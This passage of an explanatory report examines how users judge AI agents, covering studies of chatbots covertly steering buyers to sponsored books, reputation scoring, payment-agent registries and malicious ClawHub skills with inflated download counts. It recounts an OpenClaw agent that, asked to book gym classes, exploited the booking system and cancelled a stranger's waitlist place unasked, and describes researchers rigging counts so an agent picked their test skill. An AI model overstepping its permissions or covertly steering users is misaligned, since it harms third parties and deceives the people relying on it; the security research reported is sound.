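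Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether people notice when a chatbot promotes sponsored products. They had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles, expecting to receive it. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. In two conditions, sponsored books simply came first, either in ordinary search results or among a chatbot's suggestions. In the other three, the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose a sponsored book. In one of these, they added a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another, they told the chatbot to hide what it was doing. The study used five leading models as the chatbot, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

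Afterwards, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotion and, if so, which products the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the products they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had perceived no bias.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
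| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The scores are low mainly because most people noticed nothing. Only 22.3% perceived any bias when the chatbot persuaded without instructions to hide it, and 14.6% when it had such instructions. Those who did perceive bias usually named the right products, in 80% of cases without the instructions and 68% with them. Even the 14.6% may overstate how well people detected the hidden persuasion because, judging from the published scores, about one person in ten also perceived bias when sponsored books merely came first.

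The labels raised the detection score but did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw which products were sponsored without realizing that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion.

The chosen book did not reveal the steering either. Participants could exchange it for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, but it is a weak one because most people in every condition preferred the dollar. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions. Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, they were also no worse on average than the others. A real sponsor might pay to promote something overpriced,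 which would cost buyers more but might also be easier to notice.

The chatbots steered people partly through what they wrote about the unsponsored books. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot attached more caveats to the unsponsored ones or described them more flatly. The researchers did not vary these techniques, so they can't be sure that the techniques caused the choices. But if they did, the steering affected the comparison that a user would rely on to judge the recommendation.

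Earlier experiments found that more people noticed being steered. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, used GPT-4 to steer people towards one of two products in a hypothetical purchase. About 61% noticed. Roughly 36% would have chosen differently if the assistant had steered them the other way. Steering affected people who noticed it, but less than those who did not.

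*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested a chatbot that worked products into its answers to everyday requests such as meal plans and cover letters. Of the 179 participants, 57 saw no ads and the rest saw ads with or without a "Sponsored" link. Depending on the condition, 67% to 88% of those who got ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. About half of those shown the link said they hadn't noticed it. The chatbot advertised in every answer that was even remotely relevant, and people may find occasional ads harder to spot.

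These rates vary too much for any one of them to represent steering in general. Choosing between two products differs from browsing thousands of books, and the studies asked different questions about what people had noticed.

An assistant can also steer users through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this in a synthetic test without human participants. In a hypothetical case, a sponsored laptop has an excellent battery but is heavy. The assistant asks about battery life but never about weight, which matters more to the user. The user answers truthfully, and a system with no information about the sponsorship makes the final recommendation. It picks the sponsored laptop because that laptop fits the answers, so nothing in the recommendation itself would look wrong.

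Users can partly protect themselves from sponsored recommendations by adding a short instruction. In *Just Ask for a Table*, the most effective of four such instructions reduced these recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. Only people who already suspect steering are likely to try this.

In the experiments with people, participants read what the assistant wrote and made the choice themselves. An agent that buys on its own could order the sponsored product without persuading anyone, and the user would have less evidence for detecting a bias. However, the researchers wrote the assistants' instructions, so the findings show what assistants can do unnoticed. They are not evidence that Muse or any other agent on the market steers its users this way.

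### A better place in the queue

Steering leaves the user with something worse than they might have had, but an agent can also get the user exactly what they wanted by means they would have rejected. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man named Andrew had asked OpenClaw, running on Claude, to book his gym classes. According to the Indian Express' retelling, *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, the agent reported within minutes that it had found a way to book classes several weeks ahead, far beyond what the gym allowed. Andrew, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, then asked whether it could move him to the top.

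The agent replied that Andrew was already third on the list. It had tried cancelling the first person's place to test whether the booking software allowed it, and the cancellation went through. Andrew told the agent to put the person back, but it couldn't. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, it apologized and promised not to touch anyone else's place. Andrew then had it report the flaw to the software's provider.

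Andrew could not have learned any of this from his new position on the waiting list. People often drop out of waiting lists, and a move from fourth to third looks the same whether someone has changed their plans or an agent has removed them. He found out because the agent told him. The early bookings, however, could have made him suspicious without any message from the agent if he knew how far ahead the gym allowed people to book, because a class booked far beyond that limit was too good a result to have come about within the rules.

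The person who lost their place had even less information. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* points out that nothing in the account suggests anyone told them why. They might have blamed the gym or assumed they had never joined the list. Harm to other people is therefore hard to trace, because neither the user who benefits nor the person who loses out sees how the two outcomes are connected.

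The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) linked the case to "specification gaming", in which an agent technically achieves the goal through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. Andrew had asked only whether he could move up and had not approved removing anyone. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, expects AI systems to find and exploit whatever vulnerabilities exist. If he is right, more users will receive good results that depend on a breach. One news story cannot show how often this already happens, especially since the public would probably never have heard of this case if the agent had reported only Andrew's new position.

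### How unnoticed failures affect a track record

Stefano Puntoni, a professor of marketing at Wharton, told The Indian Express that he expects people to become less reluctant to delegate as they build "calibrated trust" through experience with agents. He compared them to sceptics of Waymo's driverless taxis, who can change their minds after riding in one. But a passenger can see how the taxi drives, while someone who delegates to an agent usually sees only the result. How well experience calibrates their trust therefore depends on how many of the agent's failures they notice.

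Let *p* be the share of tasks at which an agent truly fails. Let *d* be the noticing rate, the share of those failures that the user ever becomes aware of. If the user never mistakes a success for a failure, the failure rate they see is:

noticed failure rate = *p* × *d*

If an agent fails at 10% of its tasks and its user notices 30% of those failures, the user notices a failure in only 3% of tasks (0.10 × 0.30). To this user, the agent appears to succeed 97% of the time.

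A short record without any noticed failure is even less informative. Suppose a user has given an agent 30 similar, independent errands, each with the same chance of failing, and has noticed no failures. If noticed failures occur at a rate *q*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *q*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 9.5%. A common shortcut, dividing three by the number of errands, gives 10%. The user can therefore say with 95% confidence that noticed failures occur in no more than about 10% of errands. To get the limit for all failures, the user has to divide this figure by the share of failures they notice. If they notice 30%, the agent could be failing at up to about a third of its errands.

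Clean records of this length are also common with mediocre agents. An agent that fails at 10% of tasks would fail three times in 30 errands on average, but if users notice 30% of failures, about 40% of users would notice none (0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40). Such a user would need about 200 errands without a noticed failure to conclude that the true failure rate is below 5%. At one errand a day, that takes more than six months, and if the developer changes the model during that time, the earlier errands are weaker evidence about the current agent.

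The 30% is only an illustration, and users don't know what share of failures they notice. If a user notices failures in 3% of errands, the agent could be failing at 3% with the user noticing every failure, or failing at 30% with the user noticing one in ten. The user can't tell which from the results alone, and would have to check some of the errands that seemed to go well.

The noticing rate also varies with the kind of failure. It is probably close to 100% for a flight on the wrong day. For steering, the experiment by Salvi and colleagues provides a rough estimate: about 22% of people perceived bias during ordinary persuasion, and 15% did when the chatbot hid it. At a noticing rate of 15%, a record of 30 errands without a noticed failure is compatible with steering in as many as two thirds of them. Such a record gives the user good reason to trust the agent with dates, but hardly any more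 reason than at the start to trust its choice of products.

Users sometimes blame an agent for bad luck, such as when a restaurant it chose has an unusually poor evening. This unfairly lowers their opinion of the agent, which may partly offset the failures they don't notice, but it doesn't help them find those failures.

Users can prefer the less reliable of two agents if they notice a smaller share of its failures. If one agent fails at 5% of tasks and users notice 80% of its failures, they see a failure rate of 4%. If another fails at 10% and users notice 30% of its failures, they see a rate of 3% and prefer that agent, although it fails twice as often. Ratings based on users' results can have the same bias, because people cannot report failures they never noticed.

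## Reputation from brands, ratings and registries

Someone choosing an agent for the first time has no results of their own to go by, so they have to rely on its reputation, meaning what other people know or believe about its past conduct. They can learn about its reputation from a brand name, a rating that combines users' reports, or a registry in which an organisation lists the agents it has checked.

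| | Brand | Rating | Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who observes | Customers and journalists, over many products | Users, after a task | The registrar or an auditor, often before the agent does any work |
| What they report | Whatever strikes them as memorable | How satisfied they were | Who runs the agent, what it may do, sometimes test results |
| Way of combining reports | Informal | A formula | A rule for admission |
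| What the user sees | A name | A number | Whether the agent is listed |
| What the provider can lose | Customers for all its products | Future users of the agent | Access to the market |

A registrar could look for failures that users miss, although the payment registries now under discussion are mainly about identity and permission.

### How a score combines reports

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a way to combine ratings in online commerce. If an agent has *r* good reports and *s* bad ones, its score is:

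score = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The score estimates the chance that the next transaction will go well. It is the share of reports that are good after adding one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one, so a newcomer starts at 0.5. Seven good reports and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8. The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how probable each possible success rate is, given the reports. The score is the mean of that curve.

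An agent with 96 good reports and 4 bad ones scores 97/102, or 0.95. If the raters noticed only 30% of its failures, it actually failed about 13 times, roughly three times as often as they reported. They counted the other 9 failures as successes. Correcting for this gives about 87 good reports and 13 bad ones, for a score of 88/102, or 0.86.

More ratings don't correct this error. With 100 reports, the beta distribution puts the success rate between about 0.90 and 0.98 with 95% probability, which already excludes the true figure of 0.87. With 1,000 reports in the same proportions, the range narrows to between about 0.95 and 0.97. The extra reports give a more precise estimate of how often users are satisfied, but anyone who mistakes that for the agent's success rate becomes more confident in a wrong number.

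Jøsang and Ismail also note that negative feedback can be hard to obtain. If half of the users who noticed a failure left no rating, the same 96 good and 4 bad reports would come from about 104 tasks with 27 failures, a true success rate of about 74%.

The system can give more weight to reports from people with a good reputation. It can also give more weight to reports on expensive transactions, which makes it harder to build up a score on trivial ones. To make old reports count for less, it can multiply the weight of all earlier reports by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 each time a new one arrives.

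Forgetting, or giving older reports less weight, is useful for rating agents because developers replace the models that run them. Suppose an agent has 96 good and 4 bad reports, spread evenly over time, when its developer switches to a worse model, and half of the next 20 reports are bad. If all reports count equally, the score falls only to 0.88. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, it falls to about 0.55, close to what users now experience. But the score then depends on the equivalent of about ten reports, so chance can change it a lot. Forgetting also doesn't account for failures that users never noticed.

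### Company, model, product and configured agent

An agent's reputation may belong to the company behind it, the model, the agent product, or the particular agent one user has set up, whereas an auction seller's ratings describe only that seller. When Andrew's agent cancelled a stranger's place in a gym class, the product was OpenClaw, the model was Anthropic's Claude, and Andrew had supplied the instructions. Readers of the story could have thought worse of any of these and had little to help them decide which.

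A model's reputation carries over only partly to the products that use it. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing an agent's "harness", the tools, instructions and other software around the model, altered its performance although the model stayed the same. A product's reputation also doesn't cover what users add to it, so two people who both recommend OpenClaw may be running quite different software. *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI* (Riley, 2026) reports that researchers found between 12% and 20% of the skills in OpenClaw's repository and similar collections were intentionally harmful.

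A company's brand covers the most products but gives the least detail about each. A familiar brand may persuade people to try an agent, but not to give it access to their money. Manu Kumar Jain, chief executive of the technology company G42 India, uses four or five leading agents but has given none of them access to his main email account, his credit card or UPI, India's instant payment system, according to NDTV Profit. He compares such an agent to a capable intern who has yet to earn trust. Amrish Rau, head of the payments company Pine Labs, says consumers are "still extremely uncomfortable" giving agents their card and bank details (Kawale, 2026, *From loan calls to checkout*). Both executives were giving their impressions, and neither measured how much a brand affects people's willingness to grant access.

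### Why another user's experience may not transfer

Two people's agents may behave differently, even with the same product and model, because the agents have different information about their users. Hagar tested this with TRACE, a software framework for changing one part of an agent at a time and recording what happens. TRACE uses Pi, a harness that has also run OpenClaw.

Hagar asked six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, such as which party would win the Senate. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles: three from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones, three from right-leaning ones, and one that contained a false or conspiratorial claim. Hagar varied only the agent's memory, a brief note about the user like those agents save from earlier conversations. The study tested nine memories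 and a control without one. Each model answered each question ten times per condition, for a total of 3,000 answers, and Hagar compared every answer produced with a memory to a matching one produced without one.

| Memory about the user | What Hagar measured | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Likes to read a particular publisher | That publisher among the first three sources cited | +33 points (left or centre), +39 points (right) |
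| Is a Republican | Political balance of the first three sources | 0.125 to the right |
| Is a Democrat | Political balance of the first three sources | 0.035 to the left; could be chance |
| Distrusts mainstream media and has a theory about the election's integrity | Political balance of the first three sources | 0.123 to the right |
| The same | Article with the false claim cited anywhere | +6.3 points |

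The balance scale runs from −1, if all the sources lean left, to 1, if all lean right. A shift of 0.125 is equivalent to replacing a left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one in five answers. Memories about the user's occupation had no significant effect. Neither did a memory about a houseplant, which Hagar included to check that irrelevant memories made no difference.

Some of these changes may be what users want. A person who likes a certain newspaper may be glad to see it cited, so the changes of 33 to 39 points don't measure error. Citing false articles is more worrying, although an agent can cite an article without endorsing it. Models differed widely in how often they did this, which the average doesn't show. With the memory about distrust, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cited false articles in 54% of answers, up from 24% without any memory. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 went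 from 26% to 20%, which could easily be chance, and the three OpenAI models never cited them. A user who knew only that an agent ran on "Claude" therefore couldn't have told whether to expect the Opus result or the Sonnet one.

Pooled ratings can also hide this kind of difference between users. Suppose one Opus user in ten had the memory about distrust and the rest had none. If Hagar's rates applied to them, the average would be 27%, which is close to the true rate for most users but only half the true rate for the minority. Users in that minority would learn more from others with the same memory, if they could identify them.

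Two friends whose agents gave different answers probably couldn't find the reason by comparing their questions, because users can't see much of the relevant text. In the experiment, the harness placed the memory in a hidden message just before the question. Hagar notes that users of commercial products often don't edit the memories themselves and often don't know how much the system has stored. Tool descriptions, which users rarely read, also affect behaviour. In earlier research, making a description longer or more positive could lead agents to choose that tool more often.

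Hagar's results may not carry over to commercial agents, which have their own harnesses and accumulate many memories, whereas the experiment used one or two sentences. The study also concerned sources for political questions, and memory may have a stronger or weaker effect on an agent's choice of hotel.

Permissions and instructions can matter as much as memory. If another Marketplace seller had chosen "allow one time" where Robb chose "allow always", Muse would have had to ask before sending the address again. That seller might have given Muse five stars, and both sellers would have been reporting honestly on the same product.

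The model may also have changed since other people reviewed it. TRACE records both the model name the researcher requests and the one the provider reports, because a name may not always refer to the same underlying model. An ordinary user reading a three-month-old review can rarely compare even these names.

### What a provider has to lose

Reputation can also influence how an agent behaves, because providers want to keep their customers. *A Survey of Trust and Reputation Systems for Online Service Provision* describes shared ratings as an incentive for good behaviour. Jøsang and Ismail use the political scientist Robert Axelrod's phrase "shadow of the future" for the way expected future dealings affect how people act now. This effect is most useful where the law offers little help, as with a small online purchase that costs less than a lawsuit would.

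This incentive may remain even when users miss most failures. Suppose a provider earns a $2 commission each time its agent steers a user to a sponsored product, and loses $50 in future business if the user notices and leaves. Steering pays only if the user leaves less than 4% of the time (2/50). In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, roughly 15% of participants perceived any bias when a chatbot hid its persuasion. If the same share of users notice the steering and all of them leave, the expected loss is $7.50, which exceeds the commission. If only a fifth of those who notice leave, the expected loss falls to $1.50 and steering is profitable.

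Publicity can make the loss much larger, because one user who notices a failure can warn thousands who missed it. A Meta executive got involved in Robb's case after his posts went viral. But a story about an agent sending a stranger to someone's home spreads more easily than one about an agent overpaying by $30 for a room. Reputation therefore probably deters dramatic failures better than small, repeated losses.

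When an agent's failures are honest mistakes, reputation gives the provider a reason to fix the ones users complain about. If complaints are proportional to the failures users notice, a provider can halve complaints by halving the agent's failures or by halving the share that users notice, and ratings improve equally either way. None of the evidence here shows a provider deliberately making failures harder to notice, but a company could do this unintentionally by keeping whichever version of its agent got the best ratings.

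Someone can also build a good reputation and then exploit it. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built by rating each other favourably and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase. A provider could similarly run a loyal agent until it had millions of users and then begin to take commissions. Someone with a bad record can abandon it by changing their name, though a company with a famous brand would lose much more by doing this than an unknown developer would.

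People rely on doctors and banks whose work they cannot judge, partly because of their reputation. But doctors also need licences, their colleagues can review a patient's records, and supervisors inspect banks' books, so patients and depositors are not the only people looking for failures. Riley wants similar institutions for agents. He argues that if no filter can catch every harmful agent, the alternative is to list the agents that people can trust. He has an interest in the matter because he heads the Data Transfer Initiative, which built such a registry for companies that receive people's personal data.

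Liability would give providers something to lose besides customers. At a panel described in *BFSI Summit* (Lukka, 2026), Nirav Kamdar, chief technology officer of Amazon Pay, suggested that customers could bear the loss if they had failed to specify safeguards, but that the regulated company responsible for an agent could have to pay if the agent went beyond clear instructions. Under that rule, Robb might have been liable for choosing "allow always", and Meta for the offer below his minimum price. Someone would still have to notice the breach, but the customer could then recover the loss, which a bad review would not achieve.

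### Signed credentials and graduated authority

Some proposals would base reputation on records of completed work instead of users' impressions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) sets out a framework for people and agents that delegate tasks to other agents. It defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that depends on the task. Someone may therefore not trust an agent to sell their car, even if its history is excellent.

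One simple reputation system is a ledger whose entries nobody can alter. It records whether the agent completed each task, what resources it used, whether it met its deadlines and constraints, and how the person or agent that delegated the task rated the result. The rating is a weak point. If a user doesn't notice that an agent overpaid, the ledger permanently records a failure as a success.

Agents could also inflate their records by accepting only easy work, as Tomašev and colleagues point out. Suppose an agent fails at 2% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If 95 of its 100 tasks are easy, it will fail at about 3% overall, and a user who relies on that figure for a hard task will greatly underestimate the chance of failure.

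Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing an agent's single reputation score with a collection of signed credentials, each for a particular skill. Someone who needs a legal document translated could look for an agent with a credential in legal translation from a reputable body. A digital signature lets the user verify who issued the credential and that nobody has changed it. It doesn't show whether the issuer tested the agent properly, so the user also has to consider the issuer's reputation.

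Narrow credentials also rest on less evidence. An agent with four successes and one failure at hard tasks has a beta score of 5/7, or 0.71, but one more success would raise it to 0.75 and one more failure would lower it to 0.63. A task that depends heavily on one user's data and preferences may have no comparable record.

Under "graduated authority", an agent's freedom would depend on its record. Agents with a weak reputation would face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while those with a strong one would work with minimal intervention. If an agent's score dropped suddenly, software would withdraw its permissions. A Marketplace agent might at first only draft replies, and later close sales under $20 on its own, but still need approval each time before disclosing an address.

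Giving an agent more freedom as its record improves resembles how people give new employees more responsibility, but it can go wrong when failures are hard to notice. An agent whose failures go unnoticed builds a good record, so people oversee it less and notice even fewer of its failures. Its score may then rise even though its work has not improved. As a partial remedy, Tomašev and colleagues would delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome, and would divide tasks into smaller parts until this is possible. This helps less with credence questions, which people can't easily settle even after the work is done, such as whether the agent overlooked a better hotel.

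The framework is a proposal from researchers at Google DeepMind, who do not report building or testing it. They doubt that central registries of agents would scale, and prefer decentralised markets in which agents bid for work and present digital certificates.

### Registries of payment agents

India is planning a central registry of AI agents that pay on people's behalf. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, is developing a protocol to register, verify and authorise them. Kawale (2026) reported the plan in July in *India may allow agentic AI-led UPI transactions under new NPCI protocol*, citing unnamed people familiar with it. At the time, only users and authorised payment apps could initiate UPI payments (Raj, *Will AI be making UPI payments for you now?*). In the process Raj outlines, the agent chooses a product and generates a payment request, and the protocol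 checks that the agent is registered and authorised to act for that user. The user then approves the payment, or it goes through automatically if it falls within preset limits.

These checks could stop an impostor or an agent that spends beyond its limit, but they would reveal much less about whether an agent shops well. One of Kawale's sources said the protocol would ensure that agents follow their instructions, but another said the NPCI would keep logs of transactions without seeing what people bought. Those logs might let it detect an excessive payment, but not an order for the wrong rice or a preference for a sponsor's brand. Users would therefore be mistaken to take registration as evidence that an agent buys the right things.

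In *When AI starts spending, India needs a new grammar of consent*, Sakhuja writes that a registry can show which agent acted but not who is responsible. If a customer disputes the agent's choice of merchant, a record that the agent paid that merchant ₹1,850 does not settle the dispute. She wants records to also show what the user requested, how the agent interpreted the request and why it paid.

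The NPCI had planned to launch the protocol at a conference in Mumbai on 10 September 2026, but told the industry late the previous evening that it was on hold. The NPCI still needed clearance from the central bank and expected to spend the next few months on concerns such as user protection and liability, according to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026). At the conference, its chairman confirmed that it was examining ways to identify and authorise agents, according to The New Indian Express's *AI agents move closer to UPI payments as India builds authorisation framework*. Rising Kashmir's *The Autopilot Paradox*, an opinion piece that cites a report of 30 October, still describes the system as in preparation, with no published spending limits.

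Other organisations are working on the same problem. Visa, Mastercard and Ant International have begun a common "Know-Your-Agent" framework, The New Indian Express reports. According to NDTV Profit's *NPCI Plans Vetting System For AI-Driven UPI Transactions*, Microsoft, Google and Amazon have already created agent registries. The schemes have reached different stages:

| Scheme | Purpose | Status in November 2026 |
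|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues' framework | Match an agent's freedom to its record | Proposal |
| NPCI protocol and registry | Verify agents that pay through UPI | In development |
| Know-Your-Agent | Identify agents across payment systems | In development |
| Microsoft, Google and Amazon registries | List agents for commerce | Created |
| Data Transfer Initiative's registry | Vet recipients of personal data | Built for data transfers, not for agents |
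| Pine Labs' P3P | Protocol for payments by agents | Rolled out |
| Cashfree Wallet | Let agents spend within a user's limits | Launched, for bill payments only |

Some payment products protect users without requiring them to know an agent's reputation. According to CiOL's *Cashfree Brings WebMCP To Checkout As AI Agent Payments Go Live*, the Indian payments company Cashfree built a checkout for agents in which the customer still approves each payment, and planned to begin live transactions on 6 November. Kawale's November article describes Cashfree's wallet, which launched on 24 November and lets agents pay on their own. Users load money into it and set a budget and rules, and the agent never sees their card or bank details. India's UPI network already has a similar feature, Reserve Pay, which sets money aside for several payments. *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network*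 (Apetrei, 2026) reports that banks currently limit the reserved amount to about $105 for up to 90 days.

A fixed budget at least lets someone who knows almost nothing about an agent's record decide how much money to put at risk, but it would not have helped Robb with his address.

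## Recommendations from other users and popularity counts

Many people hear about an agent from a friend, a colleague or a stranger's post before they look up any rating. Social influence or pressure helped bring most of Peng and Li's interviewees to such agents. A recommendation can create trust before a person uses an agent, but it covers only what someone chose to mention, not every task as a full performance record would.

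### What a recommender knows

The person recommending an agent usually hasn't seen its actions either. *Agents Unleashed*, a DeepLearning.AI article about OpenClaw, describes a user who told his agent to build more agents and was woken within a week by a phone call from it. He claimed that it had registered a phone number, connected to a voice service and waited until morning to call, on its own. He could observe the call, but the rest is his account of how it came about, and people who repeat the story add no evidence to it.

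Demonstrations also tend to overrepresent an agent's successes. Suppose an agent can plan a complicated trip correctly in 20% of attempts. Someone who films ten attempts has an 89% chance of recording at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and viewers may see only that one. This can happen even if each person tries only once. If 1,000 people each try a task that the agent completes 1% of the time, about ten will succeed, and they are probably more likely to post about it than the people whose attempts failed.

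A recommender may also take precautions that people who follow the recommendation don't copy. Matt Fredrikson, a Carnegie Mellon computer engineering expert who founded the AI security company Gray Swan, told CBS News that he gives his agents a fair bit of autonomy. He also monitors them closely with tools his company builds. Someone who gave their agents the same autonomy without the monitoring would take a larger risk than he does.

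### How a crowd can settle on the wrong agent

An agent's popularity can mislead a whole crowd, even though it seems reasonable to assume that the people who chose it know something. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how this kind of assumption can lead to what they called an information cascade, in which people disregard their own information and copy those before them, although each person is reasoning sensibly.

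Suppose people choose one after another between agents A and B. One is better, and at the start it is equally likely to be A or B. Each person has a private signal, such as the impression from a short trial, that points to the better agent two times in three. People see the earlier choices but not the signals behind them.

1. The first person follows their own signal, so their choice reveals it.
2. The second person also follows their signal if it agrees with the first choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and the second person tosses a coin.
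3. If the first two people both chose A, the third chooses A whatever their own signal. Two choices of A are 2.5 times as likely if A is better than if B is, which gives odds of 5 to 2. A signal for B halves these odds to 5 to 4, which still favours A.
4. The fourth person knows that the third would have chosen A in any case, so the third choice tells them nothing new. They choose A for the same reason, and so does everyone after them.

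If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person starts afresh.

Now suppose that A really is better. The first two people both choose A with probability 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9. They both choose B with probability 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they differ, and the process begins again. The chance that the crowd eventually settles on B is therefore:

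(2/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7 ≈ 29%

One person relying on a single signal would be wrong 33% of the time. A crowd of a million does barely better, because there is a 95% chance that it has settled by the fourth person, and the people after that add no information. This assumes that people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced. If they followed their own signal instead, the crowd would be wrong 20% of the time. If people published their signals and went with the majority, a group of 101 would be wrong less than once in a thousand.

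A cascade is easy to break because the odds in favour of A stay at only 5 to 2, however many people have chosen it. One published test that favours B and is as reliable as a private signal would lower the odds to 5 to 4, and the next person whose own signal favoured B would then choose B.

However, the model's assumption that each person's signal is more often right than wrong is too optimistic for agents. Most people in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues did not notice the chatbot's hidden persuasion. If a personal agent steered its users as discreetly, most of them would have a good impression of it, and they would still be misled even if they shared all their impressions.

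### What the counts for OpenClaw and Muse measured

Peter Steinberger, a software developer, released the AI agent OpenClaw in November 2025. It became popular in late January, after a post about it on the technology forum Hacker News. According to *Agents Unleashed*, the project attracted 2 million visitors within a few days and gained stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, faster than any project before it. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that it had 83,000 stars and that technology influencers had promoted it widely.

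Steinberger was more cautious than the crowd. In a post that The Stack quotes, he wrote that "most non-techies should not install this" because it was unfinished. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* also describes OpenClaw as unsuitable for casual use, and cites a report that one in five organisations had deployed it without approval from their IT department.

Muse had a large company behind it and spread even faster among ordinary consumers. *Meta's new Muse AI app tops charts, draws strong reviews* (The Business Times) cites Sensor Tower figures of more than 902,000 downloads in the six days after its launch on 8 September. *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app* (Hall, 2026) reported on 18 September that it led the free iPhone chart in the United States. A few days later, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Surges To Top Of U.S. App Store* (RTTNews, 2026) put downloads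 at more than 2.5 million.

This popularity could reflect very little experience. Someone who installed Muse on the first day and gave it one errand a day would have given it about ten by the time it led the chart. Seeing no failures in ten errands is compatible with a noticeable failure rate of up to 26%, and most users had tried fewer than ten.

Analysts at Evercore ISI, an investment research firm, wanted to know whether people would use Muse, and concluded from its early popularity that Meta "has a hit on its hands". Download figures are useful for judging demand, but much less useful for judging whether it is safe to give Muse access to an inbox. RTTNews reported that while Muse was at the top of the chart, Amazon was blocking it from its shopping site over concerns about credentials and account data.

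| Count | What it records | What can raise it apart from good work | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars | Accounts that marked a project | Bookmarking, goodwill, bought stars | Whether those people ran the software |
| App downloads | Installations | Publicity, curiosity, a free version | Errands, failures, use of Muse inside WhatsApp |
| Chart position | Downloads relative to other apps | The same, plus the attention a high position brings | How well any of the apps work |
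| Skill downloads | Recorded requests for an add-on | Automated requests | Whether the add-on is safe |

### Popular skills that carried malware

The last row matters most for people who use add-ons, called skills, with OpenClaw. They can get skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace where anyone can publish. *Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, found that ClawHub's search results showed each skill's download count and ranked frequently downloaded skills higher.

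Meller (2026), writing for the password company 1Password in *From magic to malware*, found that the most downloaded skill at the time was malicious. It claimed to be a tool for Twitter, but its setup instructions led to software that steals saved passwords, browser sessions and other credentials. Meller does not report that anyone had faked the download count. Genuine downloads may have put the skill at the top, each making it look safer to the next person.

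OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) also identified 386 malicious skills in late January and early February. One account's skills had been downloaded almost 7,000 times, and some of them were among the most downloaded on ClawHub.

Other researchers showed that the counts could be false. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, told The Stack that he published a harmless test skill and raised its count above 4,000. The skill reached the top of the chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before he stopped the experiment.

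In March 2026, Silverfort's researchers reported a flaw in how ClawHub counted downloads, which they had used to put a test skill first in its category. Within six days, the skill had run about 3,900 times, in more than 50 cities and at several public companies. The number of people affected was probably lower, because one user can run a skill repeatedly. The researchers then asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent chose theirs and explained that the skill had the highest score, which was partly based on downloads. A user who left the choice to the agent would have relied on the false download count without seeing it. The developers fixed the flaw within 24 hours.

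Audits disagree about how common harmful skills were:

| Audit | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 confirmed | 2% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 likely | 2% |

Koi's figures come from eSecurity Planet's *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub*, which also reports that 335 of the 341 skills belonged to a single campaign. The security company Snyk and *ClawdPwned* found much lower shares of malicious skills, perhaps because they examined the marketplace at a different time or counted differently. Even the lower shares are only slightly reassuring for someone who sorts by downloads, since attackers have the most reason to push their skills to the top of the list.

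After the early findings, ClawHub began to screen skills for malware. Unit 42, a security research group at Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked between February and May. OpenClaw has since deleted them.

### Whether endorsement changes what people do

Neither O'Reilly nor Silverfort had a comparison skill with an honest count, so they can't show how many people would have installed their skills with one. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, made such comparisons in two randomised experiments with packages of reusable code in the programming language Python.

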